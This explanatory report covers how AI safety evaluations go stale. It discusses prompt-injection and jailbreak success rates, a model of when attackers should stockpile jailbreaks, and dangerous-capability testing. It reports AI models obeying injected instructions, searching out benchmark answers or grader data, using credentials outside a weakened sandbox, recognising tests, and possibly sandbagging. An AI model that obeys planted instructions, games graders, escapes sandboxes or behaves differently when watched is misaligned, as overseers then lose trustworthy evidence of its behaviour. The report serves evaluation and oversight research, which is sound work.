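Only 8,648 of the 272,000 attempts succeeded, or 3.2%. The rate ran from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates look far milder than the 90% and above in *The Attacker Moves Second*, but they count something different. The competition's figure is the share of individual tries that worked, and the other is roughly the share of targets that fell after a long search. If each try had an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k tries would be

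1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and attempts are independent, 100 attempts give a 39% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failure and some targets may be impossible to break. But a model with a 0.5% success rate per attempt may still be one that most patient attackers will eventually get past. The per-attempt rate is the right figure for an attacker who sends one untested email to many people. If 10,000 agents read it, about 50 would follow its instructions.

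Attacking a defence also takes less patience than it used to. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a workshop paper, describes giving coding assistants such as Claude Code the source code of three recent defences. The assistants worked out how each defence operated and wrote attacks that raised attack success rates by up to 50 to 60%. An attacker with such an assistant no longer needs much expertise, at least when the defence's code is public.

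### What fixed tests can still detect

A fixed set of attacks is a poor guide to how a model will fare against a determined attacker, but it can show that a model has changed. In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same misleading inputs every week from January 2024. Most were classification questions reworded slightly to make a model give the wrong label. GPT-3.5's scores shifted abruptly between 12 and 19 February. According to OpenAI's release notes, the company switched users of the general GPT-3.5 name to a newer version on 16 February.

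Across several generations of the GPT, Llama and Qwen models, Liu and colleagues found that upgrades did not reliably improve resistance to attacks. One version of GPT-3.5 was the best of three at refusing jailbreaks and the worst at classification. It scored 19% on ordinary, unaltered questions about the sentiment of a sentence, compared with 87% for the version before it and 74% for the version after. A fixed test can detect such a drop, but someone has to read the answers to explain it. In this case, part of the reason was that the model often ignored the required answer format, so the low score doesn't mean that it had become easier to fool.

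Fixed sets of attacks are more useful if their owners keep adding to them. Google says it catalogues new attacks on its Workspace products from internal and external programmes, including teams of human testers, to update its defences before criminals use the attacks.

Ranking models by a fixed test is risky because the ranking can change with the attack method. Cisco's security researchers tested 15 commercial models with single prompts and then with conversations in which the attacker could build up gradually or rephrase after a refusal. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the attack success rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% with single prompts to 73% in conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high rate with single prompts but the lowest of all the models in conversations, at about 8%. A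 buyer who relied on the single-prompt scores would have rejected the model that was most resistant to attacks in conversation.

A model's settings also affect how often attacks succeed. Turning on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast roughly halved its 88% rate in conversation. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) kept the model, the harmful question and the jailbreak the same, varied only the context in which the model received them, and found that the result depended on that context. It concludes that a success rate measured in the model's plain state gives an incomplete picture.

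### Attacks held in reserve

All of these tests use attacks that somebody was willing to reveal. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* uses a simple model of an attacker's choice to argue that the strongest attacks may be missing. Using a jailbreak makes it easier for the developer to discover and block, and next year's models will be more useful to criminals than today's, so someone with a good jailbreak may do better to wait.

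Suppose a jailbreak has a half-life of h months, meaning that its chance of still working halves every h months. Suppose also that its value grows by the same amount each time models' capabilities double, which takes τ months. The expected value of waiting Δ months, compared with using the jailbreak now, is

U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

The first factor shrinks with time and the second grows. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay:

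Δ* = h / ln 2 − τ ≈ 1.44h − τ

If the answer is negative, the attacker should act at once. The essay sets τ at about 4.3 months, based on measurements by METR, a research organisation that tracks the length of tasks AI systems can complete. At that value, waiting is worthwhile only if the half-life is longer than about three months. The best delay is 4.4 months for a half-life of six months and 13 months for a half-life of a year. In the one-year case, waiting nearly doubles the expected value.

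The conclusion depends almost entirely on the half-life h, which nobody has measured for secret jailbreaks. The attacks on Gemini offer a rough guide for known ones. Their success rate fell from 92% to 18% in one model generation, which is 2.35 halvings. If a generation lasts four months, the half-life is only 1.7 months, too short for an attacker to gain by waiting. But Google had those attacks while training the new model, so an attack that no defender has seen would probably last longer.

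The model also leaves out reasons to use a jailbreak right away. A criminal may want money now or fear that a rival will use the same trick first, and some jailbreaks may keep working if used quietly. There is no direct evidence that anyone is stockpiling jailbreaks, though the essay's comparison with software flaws, which people do stockpile, makes it plausible. If it is happening, the record of past attacks understates what a new language model will face, most of all just after the release of a much more capable one.

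### Has anyone solved prompt injection?

By 2026 several models resisted attacks that had beaten every model a year earlier. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In 129 scenarios where the model used a web browser, no attack succeeded when Anthropic's products also scanned incoming data and blocked dangerous actions, though a sample of that size is consistent with a true rate as high as about 2%. Without those safeguards the success rate was 3.7%, worse than the 0.93% of Anthropic's Sonnet 5.

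*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defensive set-ups against an automated attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds and more than 20,000 attacks. It reports that every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The only defence that held was again outside the model. It was ordinary program code that checked each reply before sending it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Checking a reply for a known secret is easier than recognising a harmful action, so this result may not carry over to agents that send emails or make payments.

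The best evidence on the models themselves comes from *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's follow-up to its 2025 study. It found that leading models had become nearly immune to the older fixed attacks, and that human testers had almost stopped succeeding too. The researchers then had teams of AI agents search for attacks and share notes. The attacker's goal in each of the 100 scenarios was a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as logging someone's blood pressure while the user was booking a tutor. This tests whether a model obeys instructions hidden in data, but not whether it recognises dangerous actions, so it may overstate how often an attacker could cause harm.

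The table shows the percentage of scenarios the attackers broke within 150 tries, except in the last column, which uses the full budget of 320. The attackers were older models in the first two columns and Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest, in the others.

| Defending model | Gemini 3.6 Flash, 150 tries | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon, 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
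| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 30% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 13% | 34% |

Three freely downloadable models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, did worse than every Gemini model except the oldest. Even the weaker attackers succeeded against them more than 90% of the time.

The success rate of attacks on the same model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rose from 27% to 66% when a better model did the attacking, and to 95% when the attackers could also carry successful strategies over from one scenario to the next. A careful tester working before Gemini 4 Argon existed could have correctly measured 27% at the time. This is staleness in the strict sense, unlike the near-zero scores of the 12 defences, which established methods could have disproved when they came out. An adaptive test can therefore go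 out of date, as a static one can, because it uses only the attackers available when it is run.

Weak attackers can also make an improvement look smaller than it is. Between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon, the success rate of the 3.8 Flash attackers fell by 27 percentage points, from 27% to zero, and could fall no further. The success rate of Argon's attackers with the full budget fell by 56 points, from 90% to 34%. With Gemini 2.5, the recycled attacks had the opposite effect and made the improvement look larger than it was.

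## Dangerous-capability tests of language models

Developers test whether a language model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into a company's network or cause other serious harm. If evaluators fail to get the model to do something harmful, their failure supports the claim that the model cannot do it. This is reassuring in the same way as attackers failing to break a defence in a prompt-injection test.

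Developers build larger safety arguments on such claims. Part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the risk that a model acts against its developer's wishes. The argument there starts from the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. One limitation Anthropic lists is that these capabilities might be stronger than it believes.

### From a failed task to "cannot"

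Evaluators first work out how a harm would happen. They then choose a task that anyone causing it would have to be able to do, set a pass mark, and try to get the model to reach it. If the model cannot, they infer that it cannot cause the harm either. Evaluators call this a rule-out test. A model that passes may still be unable to cause the harm, because the task is easier.

In April 2026 Anthropic described such a test in the system card (the developer's report on a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with PhDs but no experience of weapons work had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for producing a difficult virus. Graders checked 18 points at which an error would make the procedure fail, and Anthropic would have treated an average below 1.8 errors as a sign of notable capability. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors, and nobody in any group wrote a complete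 protocol. For failure on the task to suggest that people using the model couldn't cause the harm, the task must be easier than causing the harm. This one is, because even a perfect protocol would be hard to carry out in a laboratory.

A model that fails a test task may still be able to help an attacker cause harm if the task isn't necessary for that harm, for instance because the attacker could take a route the evaluators never considered. The same is true if an attacker can elicit better performance from the model than the evaluators did, if the model performed below its ability in the test, or if the version in use differs from the tested snapshot. Anthropic ran its human trials on an early snapshot without the usual safeguards, then used automated scores to check that the released version had similar abilities.

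Barnett and Thiergart argue that there is no principled way to tell whether evaluators have got the most out of a model, so a test can set a lower bound on what the model can do but never an upper one. That is probably too strong, because evaluators learn something about a model's limits if they multiply the computing budget by ten and the score does not change. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, however, the result is only a lower bound.

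The claim that tests have brought out a model's relevant dangerous abilities is easier to defend for misuse by people than for a model acting on its own. For misuse, evaluators need only be better than attackers at bringing out those abilities, and they may have advantages such as a version of the model that does not refuse. They lose much of that advantage if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A model acting on its own might use abilities that no evaluator managed to bring out.

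### When better tools raise an old score

GPT-4 Turbo's score on the same software flaws rose from 5% to 71%, showing an elicitation gap, the difference between what a model did in a test and what it could do with better prompting, tools or fine-tuning. In 2023 Davidson and colleagues proposed measuring such improvements by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which developers would have to increase a model's training compute to raise its score by the same amount.

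Suppose a model's score on a hacking benchmark rises by 10 points each time training compute doubles, and a new set of tools raises an existing model's score by 15 points. The compute-equivalent gain is then

2^(15/10) ≈ 2.8

Suppose evaluators test a model and estimate that one trained with eight times as much compute would be dangerous. The developer retests whenever training compute has grown fourfold. The next model uses three times the compute, so no test is due. By then the new tools have come out, and they help the new model as much as the old one. Together the two changes are worth 3 × 2.8 ≈ 8.5 times the original compute, which is past the estimated danger level. If the developer had counted the tools, a test would have been due once training compute had grown by a factor of 1.4 (4 / 2.8).

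Barnett and Thiergart point out that some companies count improvements other than raw training compute, using a measure called "effective compute". This helps only if someone keeps measuring the gains, including those from tools that outsiders build after release. The gains also vary by task, so an average over many benchmarks can hide a very large jump on the task that matters.

The Mythos Preview system card describes a recent case, involving a test in which a model must make a piece of code run as fast as possible. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speed-up would take a person eight hours of work and a 300-fold speed-up 40 hours. It tested Claude Opus 4.6 with both its standard scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work) and an experimental one.

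| Model | Scaffold | Best speed-up | Equivalent human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Standard | 252× | Over 8 hours |
| Opus 4.6 | Standard | 190× | Under 8 hours |
| Opus 4.6 | Experimental | 427× | Over 40 hours |
| Mythos Preview | Standard | 399× | Over 40 hours |

With the new scaffold, the result from the same Opus 4.6 weights rose from the equivalent of less than a day's work to more than a week's. The scaffold improved the result more than replacing Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview did. In the standard runs alone, Opus 4.6 looks worse than its predecessor. Each figure is a best result, so it depends partly on luck and the number of attempts, but luck alone is unlikely to more than double the speed-up.

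Ordinary mistakes can also hide ability. Anthropic discovered during these evaluations that its software had limited models to 200,000 tokens (pieces of text) of context, even when they could handle a million. It reran Opus 4.6's tests and reached the same conclusions.

The number of tokens or turns a model is allowed affects its results as much as its tools do. When outside testers set Mythos Preview to attack simulated computer networks, the model's performance was still improving at the token limit, so Anthropic describes their results as lower bounds. For ExploitBench, a test built on 41 known software flaws, Anthropic gave every model 300 turns and used two versions of the scaffold. One version adds prompts telling the model to finish when its turns are nearly gone, or to continue if it stops early.

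The number of attempts changes the score too, as it does in prompt-injection tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists the scoring rules of about fifteen hacking benchmarks. Most use the success rate of single attempts, but OpenAI has counted a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds.

### Tests that every new model passes

A test used to rule out a dangerous capability stops being useful once models pass it, because a pass shows neither that a model is dangerous nor that it is safe. Anthropic had used a set of AI research tasks as evidence that its models could not greatly speed up AI development. Mythos Preview, like the models just before it, passed nearly all the thresholds, and Anthropic concluded that the tasks could no longer support that claim. Anthropic also ran 35 hacking challenges from the public Cybench collection, and Mythos Preview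 solved each one in all ten attempts.

Score differences between models also shrink near the top of the scale. Suppose a new model has ten times the old model's odds of solving each task. If the old model solves half of a 40-task benchmark, the new one solves 91%, or about 16 more tasks. If the old model solves 95%, the new one solves 99.5%, or fewer than two more tasks, a difference that chance could easily hide.

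When people compared Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, many of the benchmarks they used were nearly saturated, and the two models looked level. In June 2026 Epoch AI combined the scores from its list of benchmarks into one index of ability. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: three to 13 months), reaching in April a level that the trend predicted for November. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Two newer and harder tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, contributed much of the difference.

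Some benchmark results had added to the confusion because they came from an early version of Mythos Preview. That version really was close to GPT-5.5, but the one Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. According to Anthropic's system card, an early snapshot failed to take over a simulated industrial network. The April version took over Cooling Tower, a network simulated by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in three of ten attempts. If these are the same simulation, as seems likely, the system card's statement that the model "cannot" do this was out of date almost as soon as Anthropic published it.

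A test can also saturate well below 100%, because some of its tasks are impossible. Epoch AI judged that about 5% of tasks in the CyberGym benchmark had descriptions too vague for the tasks to be solved, and suspected that the true ceiling was below 95%. ExploitGym's developers estimated that models could fully exploit only 60 to 70% of its 898 flaws, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score. A reader might think that a model scoring 60% on ExploitGym has plenty of room to improve, though it is already near the estimated maximum.

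The harder tests have not lasted long either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that ExploitBench was also close to saturated by November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2. It had separated the leading models for about five months. Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of the 869 problems on ExploitGym (39%), or about 60% of the solvable ones if Epoch AI is right about how many can be solved.

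AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains that the institute has built progressively harder tests since 2023. In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' hacking abilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well beyond that trend. A test with room for two more doublings would last 16 months at the first rate and about nine at the second.

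Once their tests saturate, evaluators have to rely more on judgement. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview could not replace its researchers mainly because staff used the model every day and found that it did not come close to doing so. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months' work on its scaffold. Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

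Mythos 5.2 came closer to one of Anthropic's thresholds, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Anthropic judged that using the model inside the company fell short of that. thezvi objects that the point estimate of the speed-up was 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28, and that 32 of 100 recalculations gave 2 or more. That estimate cannot support any confident claim that the speed-up is below 2. The day after the release, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, though it based this on what it expected from future models.

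Evidence from real use is also hard to interpret. Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for discovering software flaws, so it counted the flaws that 21 organisations had recorded. The number of serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026, when selected companies received Mythos Preview, and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and more searching finds more flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already scanned. Counting flaws per dollar would correct for the amount of searching, as the sweep rate did, but no such series is public.

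### Test questions in the training data

Benchmark developers often publish their questions, and other people publish solutions, which can end up in the next model's training data, as happened with SWE-bench Verified.

Hacking benchmarks have the same weakness, since many of them use flaws that are already public. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the results of an Anthropic test in which models look for 1,829 previously published flaws. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them and Claude Opus 5.5 found 81.3%. Some of that gap could come from memory. If a model remembers the answers to a share m of the problems and solves a share s of the rest by skill, its score is

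m + (1 − m)s

Suppose the two models are equally skilled, with s at 81.3%, and only Mythos 5.2 remembers any answers. To score 89.6%, it would have to remember the answers to about 44% of the problems (m = 0.44), while Opus 5.5 remembered none. That seems unlikely, so memory probably explains only part of the gap. An engineer at Mozilla also said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results in scans of the Firefox browser. That is better evidence of skill, because such scans look for flaws that nobody has found yet, though a more thorough scan would also find more flaws.

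A leaked test makes a model look more capable than it is, so the error is on the cautious side when the test is used to show that the model lacks a dangerous capability. The leak is still harmful because the test saturates sooner, and a developer who gets an alarming score may attribute it to memorization when the model really has the skill.

Models can also find the answers while the test is running. Abdelnabi and colleagues note that agents working on BrowseComp, a test of web searching, began to identify it as a test after processing about 30 million tokens, and searched online for its specification. In one of Anthropic's AI research tasks, Mythos Preview found the data that the grader used and trained a forecasting program on it. Anthropic checks every run for such behaviour and left these runs out of the scores.

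One safeguard is to plant canaries, which are unique random strings, in a benchmark's files. A model that can reproduce a canary has almost certainly seen the files, but one that cannot may still have read a blog post that explains the solutions without the canary. Evaluators can learn more by sorting the questions by date, as researchers did with Android malware. If a model does much better on flaws that became public before its training data ended than on equally difficult later ones, the difference is probably due to memorization.

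The dates of the questions would not reveal every way a model can be familiar with a benchmark. Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that knowing a benchmark's format can help a model even if it has never seen the questions. Knowing the format could also help the model recognise that it is being tested.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so the result may not be valid. It might also deliberately do badly at a dangerous task, which researchers call sandbagging, and so be wrongly judged incapable of it.

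Evaluators can count how often a model's output or written reasoning mentions a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did something similar about 13% of the time in 2025, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. Evaluators can also look for signs of test awareness in the model's internal activity, which may be present even when the text shows none. Anthropic found such signs in about 29% of Mythos Preview's transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that part of the system card.

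The post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives higher rates for later models on a stricter measure. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading internal activity examined each transcript, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that recognising a test had shaped a concrete choice.

| Model | What the evaluators counted | Rate |
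|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Calling out the test or refusing to answer | about 13% |
| Mythos Preview | Internal signs of suspecting a test | about 29% |
| Opus 5 | Internal signs that recognition shaped a choice | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Internal signs that recognition shaped a choice | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | Internal signs that recognition shaped a choice | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | Internal signs that recognition shaped a choice | 43% |

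Only the last four rows of the table are comparable with one another. The method changed, so the table is not evidence that awareness has tripled since Sonnet 4.5.

These rates also don't measure how much recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the size, or even the direction, of the effect on Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Anthropic reported only modest effects on behaviour for Claude Sonnet 5, an earlier model whose internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use.

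Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment that they were not supposed to leave. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The last drop may overstate the improvement, because Mythos 5.2 recognized tests more often than Mythos 5.1 did.

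Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share a of the scenarios, its rate of rule-breaking in the others is the observed rate divided by (1 − a). With the recognition rates in the table, this gives 21% / 0.65 ≈ 32% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% / 0.57 ≈ 5% for Mythos 5.2, still a sixfold improvement. But those recognition rates come from other tests, and a weakened sandbox may be easier to recognise. If Mythos 5.2 had recognised 95% of the scenarios, its rate in the rest would be 62%, and the improvement might not be real.

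The best way to measure how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour is to test the same weights with and without that recognition. Anthropic did this with Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing the internal patterns that seemed to go with recognising a fake scenario. Its outputs mentioned tests much less, and in some cases it misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognition explained only part of its improvement. Suppressing internal patterns may also disturb other things, so the experiment is good evidence that recognition affects behaviour but weaker evidence of how much.

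Developers could also train a model not to mention tests, which would ruin the before-and-after comparison. Suppose a model mentions a test in 20% of transcripts and shows internal signs of recognising one in 40%. After training, it mentions a test in 2% but still shows the internal signs in 40%. The fall from 20% to 2% reflects only a change in what the model writes. If the developer then trained the model until the internal signs disappeared too, evaluators could not tell whether it had stopped recognising tests or its recognition had become harder to detect.

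Even without such training, mentions of tests can change for unrelated reasons. Mythos Preview mentioned them about 30% more often than Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mostly to more refusals and different wording, and less to a large change in how the model reasoned about tests. It would be sounder to train models to behave the same whether or not they recognise a test. Anthropic asks for this in its published principles for Claude, which also allow the model to say when it suspects a test.

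Evaluators can partly counter sandbagging by fine-tuning a model on a dangerous task, which should bring out an ability that it was holding back. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this requires examples of the task done well, which do not exist for abilities beyond those of any human. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list evaluations that still work when a model recognises them as an urgent research priority.

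### Checking whether a result still holds

New, unpublished questions address leaks and, if they are hard enough, saturation. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a task from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, that required the model to predict how well RNA sequences would work and design better ones. Dyno had never published the data. It had also given the task to 57 people from the American job market since 2018, which provided a scale that does not depend on other models. Mythos Preview's average score beat three-quarters of the people on both parts of the task but did not beat the best person.

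A new set of questions may be easier or harder than the old one, so evaluators need to run an older model on it too, to tell what has changed. Outside testers did this for Mythos Preview with an unpublished machine-learning problem. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the problem's five key insights, and the older Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. Five insights is a very small sample, and the testers noted that the problem may suit AI unusually well because solutions are easy to check. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest keeping a fixed set of tasks for comparison over time and adding a changing set from recent vulnerabilities and competitions.

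Trials with people are slow and usually small. In Anthropic's virology trial, the group with only internet access had six members. People who used Opus 4.5 made 5.6 critical errors on average, and those who used the newer Opus 4.6 made 6.6. But the Opus 4.5 group could spread their 16 hours over four days and the Opus 4.6 group over three, so the result is poor evidence that the newer model was less helpful.

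Rerunning an old test with better tools requires access to the old model, and outsiders often get only the finished product. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, when outside evaluators tested Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, its filters either refused flagged questions or passed them to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, depending on how the evaluators accessed Fable 5. The switch appeared only in a separate log, so a careless evaluator could have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers.

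A change in a model's filters can look like a change in its ability. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early use. Suppose the filters block 40% of a benchmark's questions for the old version and 18% for the new one, and both versions correctly answer 70% of the rest. An evaluator who scores blocked questions as failures would report a rise in score from 42% to 57%, although the model had not improved.

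Evaluators can avoid the filters by testing before release, but then they have little time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that evaluators typically get days rather than weeks. AISI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Longer access lets evaluators design tests for the particular model, fix faults and rerun everything. Without it, they are more likely to miss a dangerous ability, the error that matters most for a "cannot" claim. Outside tests of Mythos Preview's AI research ability took so long to run that the testers could do only a limited number of experiments.

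Evaluators with early access can also test a different version from the one released. METR's early version of Mythos 5.2 was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released, so a finding that it lacked a dangerous capability would also apply to the released model. That inference fails for Mythos Preview, whose early version was weaker than the released one. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep stable access to a model even after a newer one replaces it, which would also let them test older models with new tools.

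## Rules for when an AI model must be tested again

A finding that a model lacks a dangerous ability may go out of date while people are still using the model, so developers need rules for when to test the model again. A rule can require a new test after a fixed time, with each new release, once training compute has grown by a set factor, after a material change to the model or its use, or when new evidence about attacks appears. The rules leading companies now follow rely mostly on fixed time intervals and on the developer's own judgement of which changes are material.

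### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026) commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every 3-6 months. Each report covers every model Anthropic offers to the public on a chosen date up to 30 days before publication. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than any whose main risks it has already analysed in public. It must do the same within 30 days of deciding that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones.

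These rules require publishing an analysis, which is not quite the same as requiring a test. A Risk Report must include evaluation results for each model it covers, but the policy doesn't limit how old those results can be.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published no later than May 2026, explains how the company meets its obligations under Californian law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI promises a new risk assessment if it has good reason to think that the basis for accepting a model's risks "has been materially undermined". Its examples are further training that materially changes what the model can do, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident.

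OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code. The exemption for unchanged capabilities is a weak point, because an unchanged model can become easier to attack. Better attackers raised their success rate against Gemini 3.8 Flash from 27% to 66%, though the model itself stayed the same. A developer in that position would have to rely on the "materially undermined" clause to prompt a new assessment.

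The release of a new model is the most familiar trigger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main internal rulebook on severe risks, calls for capability tests during development and before deployment. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI added a review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. This closes a gap, since employees may use a powerful model long before the public does. Anthropic describes a similar review before internal use in its August 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require risk assessments before companies train new frontier models or deploy them internally, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

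Lawmakers have mostly required retesting at fixed intervals. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes an Illinois law that requires annual outside audits of large developers from 2028, and a bill in the US Congress that would require outside assessments every six months. The paper recommends a stricter rule, under which a finding would cover only the version, components, integrations and uses that the evaluators examined. An updated model would therefore need reassessment even if the last audit was recent.

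### Growth in compute compared with the calendar

Compute triggers were more prominent in the companies' first policies. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy treated a fourfold increase in effective compute as a reason for new tests. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase. Anthropic's current rules on the timing of Risk Reports do not mention compute.

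Whether that makes testing more or less frequent depends on the pace of progress. In an example that Anthropic gives, training compute triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that pace:

Growth in six months: 9^0.5 = 3-fold

Time for fourfold growth: ln 4 / ln 9 ≈ 0.63 years, or 7.6 months

If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it triples in six months, so a rule requiring a new test every six months is slightly stricter than one requiring a test after each fourfold increase. But the six-month rule protects less when progress speeds up. Suppose AI accelerates research so much that one year brings two years' progress, the pace Anthropic uses to define "dramatic acceleration". Effective compute would then grow 81-fold in a year. The fourfold rule would require a test every 3.8 months, while under the six-month rule effective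 compute could grow ninefold between tests.

Rules that require retesting after a set increase in compute have a weakness, which *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains. Developers hope that a milder ability will appear before the dangerous one and serve as a warning. If the dangerous ability appears at g times the compute of the milder one, a developer who tests after every k-fold increase in compute is sure to see the warning in time only if k is smaller than g. Nobody can predict g, and the two abilities might appear together.

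Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold safety buffer of this sort. According to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted in October 2024 that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. It had used observations and rough predictions instead.

### One model over six months

Suppose a developer tests a model fully and releases it on 1 January. On 1 March the developer connects it to a tool that runs code on other computers. On 1 May it fine-tunes the model for software work, using 2% of the compute used in the original training. On 15 June someone else publishes a jailbreak that gets past the model's filters. The table shows when various rules would require a new assessment.

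| Rule | Tool, 1 March | Fine-tune, 1 May | Jailbreak, 15 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold growth in raw training compute | No | No | No |
| Fourfold growth in effective compute, counting tools | No | Yes, 1 May | No |
| New assessment every six months | 1 July | 1 July | 1 July |
| New assessment with each release | No | 1 May, if it counts as a release | No |
| Anthropic's separate analysis | No | 1 May, if "significantly more capable" | No |
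| OpenAI's material-change clause | 1 March, if risk rises materially | 1 May, if abilities change materially | 15 June, if it undermines the case for release |
| Finding limited to the exact system, as Kalkar and colleagues propose | 1 March | 1 May | Only through monitoring |

The second row assumes that the tool is worth 2.8 times the original compute and the fine-tune 1.5 times, for a combined factor of 4.2. It also assumes that someone has measured both gains.

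Under the six-month rule, the model runs for 122 days with an untested tool and 61 days with an untested fine-tune. Anthropic's Risk Reports could leave a longer gap. If the company published one on 1 July with a coverage date of 1 June, the report would not have to cover the jailbreak, and the next might not appear until 1 January. Anthropic also responds to jailbreaks in other ways, including bug bounties, attacks by its own testers and threat monitoring. These may lead to a quick repair, but repairing the filter changes the system, and none of the company rules in the table clearly requires a full assessment of the changed system. The rule that Kalkar and colleagues propose would require one.

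OpenAI's material-change clause is the only company rule that could apply to all three events, and in each case the outcome depends on what OpenAI considers material. The clause also works only for changes the developer knows about. If an outside programmer had built the tool, the developer might not have found out in March.

### How firm the promises are

Discretion of this kind was common in the 12 company frameworks that Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Promises to monitor a model over time and compare the results with thresholds fall under "risk treatment", where the median was 21%. A company that copied the best commitment on each criterion from any of the 12 frameworks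 would have scored 54% in that category, so much better rules were already available.

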